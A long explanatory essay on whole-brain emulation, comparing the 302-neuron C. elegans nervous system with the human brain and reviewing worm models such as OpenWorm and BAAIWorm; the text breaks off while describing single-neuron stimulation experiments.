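# From the 302 neurons of C. elegans to the human brain: how large the simulation gap is and whether faster hardware would close it

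## What is being compared, and how large the gap is

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to reproduce a brain in software, in enough detail that the program behaves as the brain does and for the same internal reasons. No one has done this for a human brain. Discussions of when someone might do it often start from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion. Anyone can calculate a date from the ratio of these numbers and the time it takes for available computers to double in speed. The calculation assumes that computers can already run the worm's nervous system and need only become faster to run a human brain. Judging either assumption requires knowing what the two numbers count and what it would mean to run a nervous system.

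Neurons are cells that specialise in signalling. Each holds a voltage across its membrane, changes that voltage in response to other cells, and passes the result on. Most vertebrate neurons send signals as spikes, or action potentials, which are all-or-none pulses of voltage that last about a millisecond. A synapse is a contact through which one neuron influences another. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases molecules that the receiving cell detects. At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, current flows through pores between the two cells. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, at the level of single synapses, but it does not show what each neuron does with its input.

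### The worm and its 1986 connectome

Sydney Brenner introduced *C. elegans* to neuroscience after searching in the early 1960s for an animal with convenient genetics, some interesting behaviour and a nervous system small enough to map completely. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) recounts that the fruit fly, with some 100,000 neurons, seemed too complex. Synapses are too small for a light microscope, so the map had to be made with an electron microscope, which has such a tiny field of view that the animal had to be tiny too.

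White, Southgate and colleagues mapped the worm's neurons and synapses in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986). They fixed worms chemically, embedded them in resin and cut them crosswise into slices about 50 nanometres thick. They photographed the slices and followed each neuron from one print to the next, through about 8,000 prints. They listed every synapse twice, once for each partner, and rechecked any that appeared only once. The original plan was to trace by computer, but the laboratory's machine had only 64 kilobytes of memory, so people did most of the tracing with coloured pens. Emmons puts the whole effort at 15 years.

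The finished diagram describes the hermaphrodite, the self-fertile sex that makes up most of a laboratory population. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, which White and colleagues sorted into 118 classes by shape and connections. The diagram shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions.

The 1986 wiring diagram of the *C. elegans* nervous system is a composite of several worms. None of the slice series covered a whole animal, so White and colleagues joined overlapping ones, using a male for a stretch of the rear body where they had no hermaphrodite. They checked the densest region against a larva and found few significant differences. The diagram still left a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, the nerve bundle along the worm's underside. Varshney and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis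 elegans Neuronal Network*, objected that earlier attempts to assemble a full diagram had assumed, without justification, that several reconstructed neurons could stand in for others.

Later groups have mapped more worms, about ten so far, and found more variation than the word "invariant" in the 1986 paper suggests. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues cite work in which as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections differed between worms of the same age and sex. The cells are the same from worm to worm, and mostly the same ones touch each other. Whether the differences in synapses matter for a computer model is still unclear.

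Some sources give 300 neurons rather than 302. Often this is rounding. Emmons, for example, writes "around 300" in one passage and "precisely 302" in another. Some sources may also leave out two cells that run along the worm's excretory canal. OpenWorm, an open-source project to model the worm, describes these cells in its catalogue entries *CANL* and *CANR* as essential for survival but without synapses, though the same entries list some contacts from newer data. Anyone counting only the neurons that take part in the wiring could reasonably exclude them. Zanichelli and colleagues use 300 without explaining why.

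The male has 383 neurons by Emmons's count, and most of the extra ones are in the tail, where they serve mating. Network studies often use only 280 of the 302 neurons, leaving out the two canal cells and the 20 neurons of the pharynx, which form a nearly separate system that drives feeding.

### Simulation and emulation

In their 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished simulating a nervous system from emulating it, a distinction Zanichelli and colleagues adopt. A simulation, in the strict sense, gives the same outputs as the original from the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever internal means. An emulation gives the same outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of detail. Much of the literature uses "simulation" more loosely, for any computer run of a neural model, so a claim that someone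 has "simulated" a brain may mean very little unless it is clear which sense applies.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so many different internal mechanisms could produce the same text. Similarly, a modeller who matches only the way a worm crawls can do so with many different arrangements of 302 cells.

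Under this definition, whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the chosen level of detail. A model that reproduces the timing of every spike but ignores the proteins that shape it could count as an emulation at the level of spikes. Which level is fine enough to preserve behaviour or memory is an empirical question that nobody has settled for any animal.

To give the term some content, the survey's authors set out the least that a model must have before it can be a candidate. In their web summary, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, require of a "minimal brain emulation" that it

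- cover approximately all the neurons of the brain;
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use model neurons at least as detailed as point neurons;
- run at the timescale of neuronal spiking.

The report's threshold for "whole brain" is 90 percent of neurons, while the web summary's is 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. For the worm, these percentages correspond to 272 and 287 neurons.

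A model can meet these conditions and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, which researchers must measure by comparing the model's predictions with the animal. The conditions still exclude many models. For example, a program with 86 billion model neurons wired at random would match the human brain in neuron count but fail the connectome condition. The last condition also fits the worm poorly, because most of its neurons probably do not spike.

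In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025), a co-author of the survey, proposes a considerably more demanding working definition of "biologically faithful" emulation. It adds neurons with spatial structure, connections that grow and disappear, chemical modulation with feedback, and a virtual body. Schons notes that no existing model of any animal meets this definition.

### Three kinds of model neuron

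The simplest model in common use for spiking cells is the point neuron, which has no spatial structure. All its inputs arrive at one place and change one voltage. In the leaky integrate-and-fire version, that voltage V obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

where I is the input current, R the resistance of the membrane, V_rest the voltage at rest, and τ the time the cell takes to forget its input. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. The equation contains nothing about how a spike comes about.

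The Hodgkin-Huxley model supplies that mechanism. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked it out in 1952 from measurements on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. It computes the flow of ions through channels in the membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacitance. The three subtracted terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak current. Each g is the maximum conductance of one kind of channel, and each E is the voltage at which that channel's current reverses. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels' gates are open, and each follows its own differential equation. The equations generate the spike without a separate rule to insert it, but the modeller must know which channels a cell has, how many of each, and how fast they open and close.

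Both models treat the cell as a single point, but real neurons have branches. A multicompartment neuron divides the cell into connected segments, each with its own voltage and, usually, its own Hodgkin-Huxley-type channels. Current flows between neighbouring segments in proportion to the difference in their voltages. Two inputs that arrive close together on one branch can then have a different effect from the same inputs on separate branches, which a point neuron cannot represent. Each added segment requires more computation and more values that someone has to measure or guess.

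### Where the human figure comes from

For decades, textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons, usually without citing a count. The traditional counting method, stereology, involves counting cells in samples of thin tissue sections under a microscope and extrapolating to the whole structure. This is laborious for a whole human brain because cell density varies so much between regions.

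In 2005, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published the isotropic fractionator, a method that gets around the uneven distribution of cells by destroying the tissue's structure. *All brains are made of this*, a comparison of 27 mammal species, describes the first steps. The researchers grind fixed brain tissue in a detergent solution that breaks the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole, then collect the nuclei in a known volume of liquid. They shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, so that a few small samples represent the whole. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, which applies the method to carnivores, describes the counting. The researchers count all the nuclei with a fluorescent DNA stain, then use a marker for NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of nearly all neurons, to find the share that belongs to neurons. Since each cell has one nucleus,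 the number of marked nuclei is the number of neurons.

In 2009, Frederico Azevedo and colleagues applied the fractionator to the brains of only four men, aged 50 to 71. They found 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, and about 85 billion other cells. The marker misses some neurons, including the mitral cells of the olfactory bulb and the large Purkinje cells, but these are too few to shift a total in the billions. Studies that compared the fractionator with stereology found that the two methods gave similar results.

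The number of neurons varies more from person to person than the usual figure of 86 billion suggests. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, compares three studies of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that holds about a fifth of the brain's neurons. Their averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and within each study some people had about twice as many cortical neurons as others, or more. The 86 billion figure is an average over four men. Given this variation, it is accurate to perhaps ten percent for men of their age and less accurate for people in general.

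### The size of the gap

Dividing 86 billion by 302 gives about 2.8 × 10^8, so the human brain has some 280 million times as many neurons as the worm. To compare that with a trend in computing, one expresses it in doublings, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

log₂(86,000,000,000 / 302) ≈ 28.1

Uncertainty in the counts barely changes the gap when it is measured in doublings. The older human figure of 10^11 neurons gives 28.3 doublings. Rounding 302 to 300 adds a hundredth of a doubling, and one standard deviation in the human count changes the gap by about 0.14. What the counts include matters more. The worm's 302 neurons are its entire nervous system, including motor neurons along the whole body, while the human figure leaves out the spinal cord. Only about half of the worm's neurons lie in the dense region of the head that biologists compare to a brain. Comparing those 150 or so with the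 human 86 billion makes the gap 29.1 doublings.

Neuroscientists also closely study animals with neuron counts between the worm's and the human's, including the fruit fly and the mouse. The adult fruit fly has 139,255 neurons in the whole-brain connectome that Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published in 2024. Zanichelli and colleagues give the mouse about 70 million. They also list about 6,200 synapses for the worm and 50 million for the fly, and a density of some 500 million per cubic millimetre for the mouse, whose brain measures 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. They give no synapse count for the human, but common estimates run from 1 × 10^14 to 1.7 × 10^14.

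| Animal | Neurons | Doublings from the row above | Synapses | Doublings from the row above | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (hermaphrodite) | 302 | – | about 6,200 | – | about 20 |
| Fruit fly (adult brain) | 139,255 | 8.8 | about 50 million | 13.0 | about 360 |
| Mouse (brain) | about 70 million | 9.0 | about 2.2 × 10^11 | 12.1 | about 3,100 |
| Human (brain) | about 86 billion | 10.3 | 1 to 1.7 × 10^14 | 8.8 to 9.6 | about 1,200 to 2,000 |
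| Worm to human | | 28.1 | | 34 to 35 | |

Measured in neurons, the steps from worm to fly, fly to mouse, and mouse to human are similar in size, and the last is the largest. Measured in synapses, the total gap is six or seven doublings larger, a factor of about 60 to 100, and the step from worm to fly becomes the largest. The mouse row has the weakest synapse estimate. It is the volume of the entire brain multiplied by a density that matches counts from one piece of visual cortex, and other regions may well be sparser. An error in this estimate would change the sizes of the second and third steps but not the total gap.

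People also disagree on what to count as a synapse in the worm. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, gives a total of approximately 7,000, including gap junctions. *Community Detection in Complex Networks via Clique Conductance*, a paper on network analysis, counts 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 electrical junctions and 1,410 connections to muscle, which add up to nearly 8,700. That sum is less than twice the 5,000 chemical synapses reported in the 1986 paper.

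The larval zebrafish, which has become important because it is transparent, has about 100,000 neurons. This is close to the fly's count and 8.4 doublings above the worm's. Zanichelli and colleagues put the adult fish at 10 million. Elephants have more neurons than humans, an estimated 257 billion, so a raw count is evidently a poor guide to what an animal can do.

### Why a neuron is not a constant unit

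The ratio of 280 million counts a worm neuron and a human neuron as equal work for a computer, but the two signal differently. Most human neurons send spikes and little in between. Only a few of the worm's neurons appear to spike. The rest use graded signals, in which the voltage rises and falls smoothly and the output to the next cell changes with it. *Dissection of Neurochemical Pathways Across Complexity and Scale*, a 2025 review, contrasts continuous firing in the worm with binary firing in mammals.

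According to Zanichelli and colleagues, biologists believe that the worm's motor neurons rely on graded signals because they reportedly lack the sodium channels that produce ordinary spikes. But some sensory neurons, and certain motor neurons that control defecation, fire all-or-none pulses carried by calcium. Nobody has established how often they do so in natural conditions.

A program that simulates spiking neurons can save computation by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. A graded synapse transmits continuously, so this shortcut doesn't work for it. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard unit in very large models of mammalian brains, is also unsuitable for most of the worm's neurons, because its only output is a spike. A method that works for a human-sized network of these units might therefore be useless for the worm's 302 neurons.

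Worm and mammalian neurons also differ in shape and in how many connections they make. White and colleagues found that worm neurons have few branches or none and make synapses with the neighbours they run past. A typical neuron in the mammalian cortex has many branches and thousands of synapses. In the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, software detected 523 million synapses among about 120,000 neurons. That is more than 4,000 per neuron, compared with about 20 in the worm. If most of the computing goes into synapses, the synapse ratio measures the gap better than the neuron ratio does, and it puts the gap at 34 or 35 doublings.

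Human neurons differ greatly in how many inputs they receive. Azevedo and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, and about 69 billion of them, or four-fifths, are in the cerebellum. The great majority of those are granule cells, very small neurons that each receive input at only a handful of synapses. A large cortical neuron may receive thousands of times as many inputs. In number of inputs, the typical cerebellar neuron is therefore closer to a worm neuron than to a cortical neuron.

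The worm's individual cells are complex, though. Its synapses contain about half as many kinds of receiving-side protein as a mammal's, which is a large number for an animal with 302 neurons. Those neurons fall into 118 classes, on average fewer than three to a class, so single cells do work that a larger animal can spread over a population. Zanichelli and colleagues cite experiments in which individual neurons stored a memory of a chemical concentration, and others in which one neuron regulated several behaviours. A model of a mammal's cortex may still show the right average activity when many of its cells are slightly wrong, but a model of the worm has much less room for error in any one cell. The measurements needed to model each cell accurately are scarce, and direct electrical recordings exist for only a small part of the worm's nervous system.

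## The computer models of the worm that have been built

The worm's connectome does not include the strengths of the synapses or the electrical properties of the cells, both of which are needed to simulate the nervous system. Modellers have guessed these values, borrowed them from other cells, or adjusted them until the model did something that a worm does. How much one can learn about the worm from a model's behaviour depends largely on how its makers set these values.

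### The first attempts

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a biophysical model of the worm's crawling in 1991. In the late 1990s, a team at the University of Oregon and another in Japan published plans for more ambitious models that would use the 1986 wiring diagram. According to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, neither team carried out its plan.

By 2005, Suzuki and colleagues at Hiroshima University had a working model of the circuits that control movement, called the Virtual C. elegans. Their simulated worm responded to a virtual poke on the head and did little else. They knew the wiring but had no measurements of the neurons' electrical properties, so they used machine learning to search for values that made the simulated worm respond to a poke as a real one does. Because the search targeted this response, the model shows only that the wiring can produce it with some set of values,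 which may be quite different from the worm's own.

David Dalrymple, at MIT, wanted to measure the values that the Hiroshima group had estimated by fitting. His Nemaload project relied on optogenetics, in which an experimenter modifies an animal's genes so that light can switch chosen neurons on or off. He planned to perturb neurons in living worms many thousands of times and record how the other neurons responded. He abandoned the project in 2012.

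### OpenWorm

Giovanni Idili, an engineer, and Stephen Larson, a neuroscientist, formed the OpenWorm team in early 2011. They wanted an open-source simulation of the whole animal in which behaviour would emerge from the physiology of its cells. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulation engine built from separate modules, so that modellers can replace one part when they have better data.

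*OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps from data to movement, starting with two databases. One holds published anatomy, including the connectome and each cell's neurotransmitters, and the other holds models of ion channels. Only a small minority of the worm's channel types have been directly recorded electrically, so the contributors build Hodgkin-Huxley models of the others from related channels in other species. They digitise curves from published experiments and use search algorithms to find parameters that fit.

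The program c302 turns these data into a runnable network. The user chooses which neurons to include and how much detail to give them (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018, *c302*). The levels of detail run from integrate-and-fire cells (level A) through single-compartment cells with ion channels (level C) to multicompartment cells (level D). At every level, all the neurons share one set of cell parameters and all the muscles share another. By default, the strength of a connection is a fixed conductance multiplied by the number of synapses the connectome shows between the two cells. c302 treats a synapse as inhibitory if the sending cell releases the transmitter GABA and as excitatory otherwise, a rule Gleeson and colleagues call a first approximation.

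Most worm neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages, so c302 also offers synapses that transmit continuously. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), a design document for the neural model, gives their equations:

I_syn = g·s·(V_post − E_rev)

ds/dt = k·σ((V_pre − V_th)/δ)·(1 − s) − s/τ

Here s is how active the synapse is, from 0 to 1, and g is its maximum conductance. The reversal voltage E_rev determines whether the synapse excites or inhibits. The function σ rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 as the sending cell's voltage V_pre passes V_th, and δ sets how steep the rise is. The constants k and τ set how fast the synapse turns on and off.

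The c302 program uses the neurons' voltages to calculate the voltage of the body-wall muscles and then the calcium inside them. A second program, Sibernetic, represents the worm's body and the surrounding liquid or gel as a large number of particles. It converts the calcium in each muscle into a contracting force and calculates how the body bends and moves. The last step is to compare the moving outline with videos of real worms.

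In 2018, signals passed only from c302 to Sibernetic. The simulated neurons received no information about the body's posture or anything it touched, and the researchers manually set the neural activity that started a run. Sarma and colleagues planned to feed forces on the skin back to the sensory neurons. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the flow as one-way, with work on feedback continuing. Without this feedback, the simulated worm can carry out a movement but cannot adjust it to its surroundings.

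#### The crawling circuit

Gleeson and colleagues built a forward-crawling circuit of 39 neurons and 96 muscles to show that c302 could produce something like behaviour. The neurons are a pair of command neurons called AVB, 18 motor neurons that excite muscles, and 19 that inhibit them. The team gave every synaptic connection the same strength because nobody had established the real strengths, and chose which connections excite and which inhibit so that the circuit would produce crawling activity.

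They also supplied several inputs from outside the model. A constant current kept the AVB pair active. Rhythmic pulses went into the first excitatory motor neuron on the worm's back and the first on its belly, in place of a pattern generator that they assumed to exist. The model left out the neurons that control the head muscles, so timed pulses drove those muscles directly. The modellers also linked neighbouring excitatory motor neurons to imitate how a bend in one part of a real worm stretches the next part and makes it bend too.

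Over five simulated seconds, waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail, alternating between back and belly as they do in a crawling worm. The rhythm came from the injected pulses, and the added links helped carry it along the body. The run therefore shows that a circuit of this shape can pass a wave along, but not where a real worm's rhythm comes from. Gleeson and colleagues say their choices about excitation and inhibition need experimental testing.

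#### Where the project stands

The 2026 design document describes a default model with all 302 neurons and 95 muscles. Each neuron is a sphere five micrometres across with the same four kinds of ion channel. The kinetics of those channels come from a 2008 model of the worm's muscle, because recordings from neurons were scarce when the programmers first wrote the code. Every chemical synapse has the same conductance, 0.09 nanosiemens. OpenWorm lists all of this under "known approximations" and plans to replace the shared values with ones specific to each cell type, inferred from the genes that type expresses.

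The document also sets standards for success. The simulated worm's speed and the wavelength, frequency and amplitude of its bends should be within 15 percent of those recorded in real worms, and it should show the right gait for crawling or swimming. The pattern of correlations between simulated neurons should correlate with the recorded pattern at above 0.5. But the document notes that the programs for extracting the simulated worm's path and comparing it with real ones may still have "to be created". It cites the 39-neuron crawling circuit of 2018 in support of its default settings. Asterisk attributes the slow progress of the past decade to a lack of data.

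### Models in which the body acts back on the neurons

Other groups had already built models with simpler neurons in which the body and nervous system affected each other. Kim and Shlizerman (2018), in *Dynamic Worm*, connected a simulated nervous system to muscles and a body, and let the environment influence the neurons in return. When they injected current into different sensory neurons and interneurons, which pass signals between other neurons, only precise combinations produced coherent forward crawling, backward crawling or turning. Shlizerman and Kim (2019), in *Dynamic Worm*, describe a version that uses the connectome of 279 neurons and lets external forces on the body alter neural activity. When they applied suitable waves of force, the body moved much like a real worm.

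*Forward and backward locomotion patterns in C. elegans* (2021) likewise reports both directions of movement from a model based on the connectome. Producing both matters because crawling forward is easy to imitate. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, Larson explains that a very simple neural network can crawl forward but has to be retrained to crawl backward. Even then, nobody knows whether the model would reverse as often as a real worm, or for the same reasons. *Dynamic Worm* produces both directions without retraining, but the experimenter sets the direction by choosing which neurons to stimulate.

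In 2025, researchers were still studying what sets the worm's crawling rhythm. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion* (2025) combines calcium recordings from the muscles and motor neurons of bending worms with an analysis of factors that include negative feedback, the strength of the connection from motor neuron to muscle, and the muscles' ability to contract. OpenWorm's crawling circuit received its rhythm from outside, so it could not show what sets it.

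### BAAIWorm

In December 2024, Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a model that connects detailed neurons, a body and an environment in a closed loop. It reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes, synapse equations and three-dimensional body.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the network as having 136 neurons, each a multicompartment model with segments shorter than two micrometres. It uses 14 types of ion channel. The National Biomedical Imaging Center, the Beijing institute where the project's leader works, says in *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* that the model covers the entire 302-neuron system. But Zanichelli and colleagues list extending it to the full network as future work, so 136 is the safer figure.

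Zhao and colleagues had recordings from five neurons, including sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons. These were patch-clamp recordings, in which an electrode sealed onto a cell measures its current and voltage directly. The team checked that each of the five simulated cells passed about the right current at each voltage. They then grouped the other 131 neurons by function and derived their parameters from the groups. The checks are good evidence for the five cells, but the model of the other 131 depends on the assumption that cells with similar jobs have similar electrical properties.

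No comparable measurements existed for the synapses, so Zhao and colleagues fitted them. An optimisation program repeatedly adjusted properties such as connection weights and delays until the network's activity resembled calcium imaging recordings from real worms. Calcium imaging tracks neural activity through a fluorescent calcium marker, whose signal changes more slowly than the neurons' electrical signals. The fitting was not strictly constrained by what is known about each neuron's transmitter, so a fitted synapse may be a different type from the real one. After fitting, the mean squared error between the simulated and recorded correlation matrices was 0.076.

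The body consists of 3,341 tetrahedra, small four-sided blocks that deform together, and 96 muscles in four rows of 24. Zhao and colleagues modeled the surrounding fluid only as thrust and drag on the body's surface, which lets the simulation run in real time at 30 frames per second. The environment contains a gradient of food concentration. At each step, the worm's sensory input depends on the concentration at its location, the network responds, the muscles contract, and the body moves to a place with a different concentration. In the published simulation, the worm zigzags toward the food, as real worms do when they follow a chemical gradient. In OpenWorm's chain of programs, food could not have affected the neurons.

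Zhao and colleagues then removed the neurites (the thin branches that carry signals and bear the synapses), the chemical synapses or the gap junctions from the model. Each removal disrupted activity across the network and impaired forward movement. The tests confirm that the simulated movement depends on these parts and does not come from the body model alone. They are weaker evidence about the real worm, because an optimiser tuned the network with all its parts in place, and removing a large part of any system tuned this way will usually make it perform worse. A stronger test would remove a single cell or connection and compare the result with real worms that lack the same one.

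At least one outside team has tried to reproduce the simulated worm's approach to food. *Frontier Approaches to Whole Brain Emulation (WBE)* (2025), an informal report without peer review, describes six weeks of work on the released code, several of which the team spent getting it to run. The simulated worm's distance from the food consistently diverged from the expected approach. The team looked for the cause in the calculation of the gradient and discussed their findings with one of the original authors in August 2025. The report does not establish whether the fault lay in the model, the released code or the team's own installation. The zigzag result is therefore less secure until someone repeats it independently.

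### What a matching correlation matrix can establish

The correlation between two neurons i and j over a recording is

r_ij = cov(x_i, x_j) / (σ_i·σ_j)

where x_i and x_j are their activities, cov is the covariance and each σ is a standard deviation. It is 1 if the two always rise and fall together, −1 if one always rises as the other falls, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The correlation matrix collects these values for every pair. For 136 neurons there are 9,180 pairs.

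Requiring a close match rules out many models. For example, if the real command neurons for forward and backward movement are active at different times, a network in which they fire together will score badly. To score well, a model has to reproduce which groups of cells across the whole network work together and which oppose each other.

The error of 0.076 is hard to judge without a comparison. Its square root, about 0.28, is a typical error per pair on a scale from −1 to 1. That would be a fairly good fit if most recorded correlations were strong. But if most were around 0.3 in either direction, a model with zero correlation for every pair would have an error of about 0.09, almost as low. The model was also fitted to these same correlations, so recordings not used in the fitting would give a more demanding test.

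Correlations also leave out much of the information an emulation needs. Since r_ij equals r_ji, the matrix cannot show which of two neurons drives the other, or whether a third drives both. It doesn't record the order of events either, because shuffling the frames of a recording in the same way for every neuron leaves all the correlations unchanged. It also doesn't record how large each neuron's signals are.

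Different sets of synaptic strengths can produce the same correlation matrix. Among 136 neurons there are 18,360 possible directed connections, twice the number of correlations. The connectome rules out most of those connections, but each remaining one has a strength, a sign and a delay, and when the activity of many neurons rises and falls together, their correlations are largely redundant. To choose between the models that still fit, experimenters have to stimulate one neuron and see which others respond, which they have begun to do in living worms.

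### Predicting activity without the wiring

In *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024) trained general-purpose neural networks to predict the worm's next moment of neural activity from its earlier activity. They did not use the connectome or model the biophysics.

Simeon and colleagues used calcium recordings of 284 worms from eight published experiments. Some worms were crawling freely, while others were immobilised, asleep or under optogenetic stimulation. No recording covered the full nervous system. The experiments identified an average of between 34 and 110 neurons per worm, and 247 of the 302 neurons were identified in at least one worm. The researchers put each neuron's signal on a common scale, smoothed it and resampled it in steps of two-thirds of a second. They trained on the first half of each recording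 and tested on the second.

The models had to beat a simple rule that predicts the next step will be the same as the current one. Calcium signals change slowly, so the rule does well. To check that their code gave no model an unjustified advantage, Simeon and colleagues also generated artificial random-walk data, for which this rule is provably the best possible. On the worm data, only the recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, did better than the rule. Feedforward networks, which use only the current step, did worse, and so did transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

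The error fell steadily with more training data. Among networks with about 580,000 adjustable parameters, it fell fastest for the continuous-time recurrent network (a slope of −0.65) and slowest for the feedforward network (−0.40). Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best models make useful predictions for 20 to 30 steps, or up to about 20 seconds. They estimate that useful predictions over 180 steps, or two minutes, would require about 30 times as much data, equivalent to about 8,400 worms.

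That estimate is consistent with the slope if error is proportional to data^−0.65 and must fall ninefold for the useful horizon to grow ninefold, from 20 steps to 180. Under this power law, doubling the data divides the error by 2^0.65, or 1.57, the figure Zanichelli and colleagues give. Reducing the error ninefold would take 9^(1/0.65), or about 29, times as much data. But the slope describes the error one step ahead, and the useful horizon may not lengthen in proportion as that error falls. The result is also very sensitive to the slope. At −0.40, the same calculation gives a factor of 243, or about 69,000 worms.

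The slope may also overstate how much recordings of new worms would help. Simeon and colleagues tested every model on the second halves of all 284 recordings, regardless of how many worms it had trained on. A model trained on ten worms was therefore tested on 274 worms that were absent from its training data, while a model trained on all 284 had trained on the first half of every test recording. Some of the improvement may come from this overlap. Noise in the recordings also limits how far the error can fall.

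Even a perfect predictor of this kind would be a simulation in the strict sense, not an emulation, because its internal parts do not correspond to the worm's synapses. An experimenter could not delete a synapse in it to learn how the worm would behave. It also has no body or senses. However, Simeon and colleagues tested their models against later activity, a test that a fitted correlation matrix cannot provide.

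### The models compared

Real worms learn, for instance, to prefer odours they have met with food and to avoid chemicals they associate with harm. In the table, learning means that the simulated worm changes through its own experience; the fitting its makers do beforehand does not count.

| Model | Neurons covered | Source of synaptic strengths | Behaviour reproduced | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
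| Virtual C. elegans (by 2005) | motor-control circuits | machine learning, fitted to the touch response | response to a poke on the head | none reported |
| Crawling circuit of Gleeson and colleagues (2018) | 39 | one value for all, with assumed signs | muscle waves for forward crawling, from an injected rhythm | none |
| *Dynamic Worm*, Shlizerman and Kim (2019) | 279 | based on the connectome | crawling forward and backward, and turning, under chosen stimulation | none reported |
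| BAAIWorm (2024) | 136 | fitted to correlations in calcium recordings | zigzag movement toward food; one informal attempt to reproduce it failed | none reported |
| Simeon and colleagues (2024) | 247, never all in one worm | no synapses; network trained on recordings | none; predicts neural activity for up to about 20 seconds | none |
| OpenWorm default (2026) | 302 | one value for all chemical synapses | basic crawling; comparison tools possibly unfinished | none; a future goal |

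## What experiments on living worms show that the wiring diagram leaves out

The synaptic strengths and electrical properties that modellers had to guess or fit are only part of what the worm's wiring diagram leaves out. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, list several properties that anatomy omits or leaves ambiguous:

- the strength of a connection, and whether it excites or inhibits;
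- how quickly the signal takes effect;
- how experience and chemical modulators change the connection;
- signals that reach other neurons without passing through a synapse.

Gene expression can help determine whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory, but many neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory substances. For example, the worm's AFD neuron has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, yet it excites AIY with a peptide. The wiring diagram also lacks the rules by which the worm learns.

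Varshney and colleagues, who revised the worm's wiring diagram, wrote in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* that knowing the wiring is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient. In 2013, Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder went further, saying that one could not go "from the wiring diagram to the dynamics of even two neurons" (quoted in Haspel, Baker and colleagues, *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, 2023).

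### One wiring diagram, two behaviours

Three neurons are enough to show the problem. Suppose neuron 1 connects to neurons 2 and 3, and neuron 2 connects to neuron 3. At each time step, the activity x of neurons 2 and 3 is the weighted sum of their inputs one step earlier, or zero if that sum is negative:

x_j(t+1) = max(0, Σ_i w_ij·x_i(t))

A stimulus holds neuron 1's activity at 1 from step 0 onward. Both of neuron 1's connections have a weight of 1. The connection from neuron 2 to neuron 3 has a weight of +1 in one animal and −1 in another.

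| Step | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 (weight +1) | Neuron 3 (weight −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and later | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If neuron 3 drives a muscle, the first animal keeps the muscle contracted for as long as the stimulus lasts, while the second twitches once and relaxes. Their connectomes would look the same. The size of the weight matters as well as its sign. At −0.5, neuron 3 would settle at 0.5 and the muscle would stay weakly contracted.

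An experimenter could try to tell the two animals apart by stimulating neuron 2 alone. Neuron 3 responds if the weight is positive but stays at zero if the weight is negative. It would also stay at zero if there were no connection, because inhibition is only visible when the receiving neuron is already active.

Observing behaviour isn't enough to determine the connection weights either. Haspel and colleagues, citing 2004 work by Prinz, Bucher and Marder, consider it essentially impossible to estimate how neurons interact from behaviour, or even from unperturbed neural activity.

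### Activating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues, at Princeton, stimulated the worm's neurons directly. They engineered a strain in which every neuron carries a light-sensitive protein system that activates the cell, and a fluorescent calcium marker in its nucleus. The neurons also carry NeuroPAL, a set of coloured labels that lets an experimenter identify individual neurons. A focused laser activated a single neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while a microscope recorded calcium in the others. Every 30 seconds the laser moved to another neuron, chosen mostly at random. The team recorded 113 immobilised but awake worms for up to 40 minutes each.

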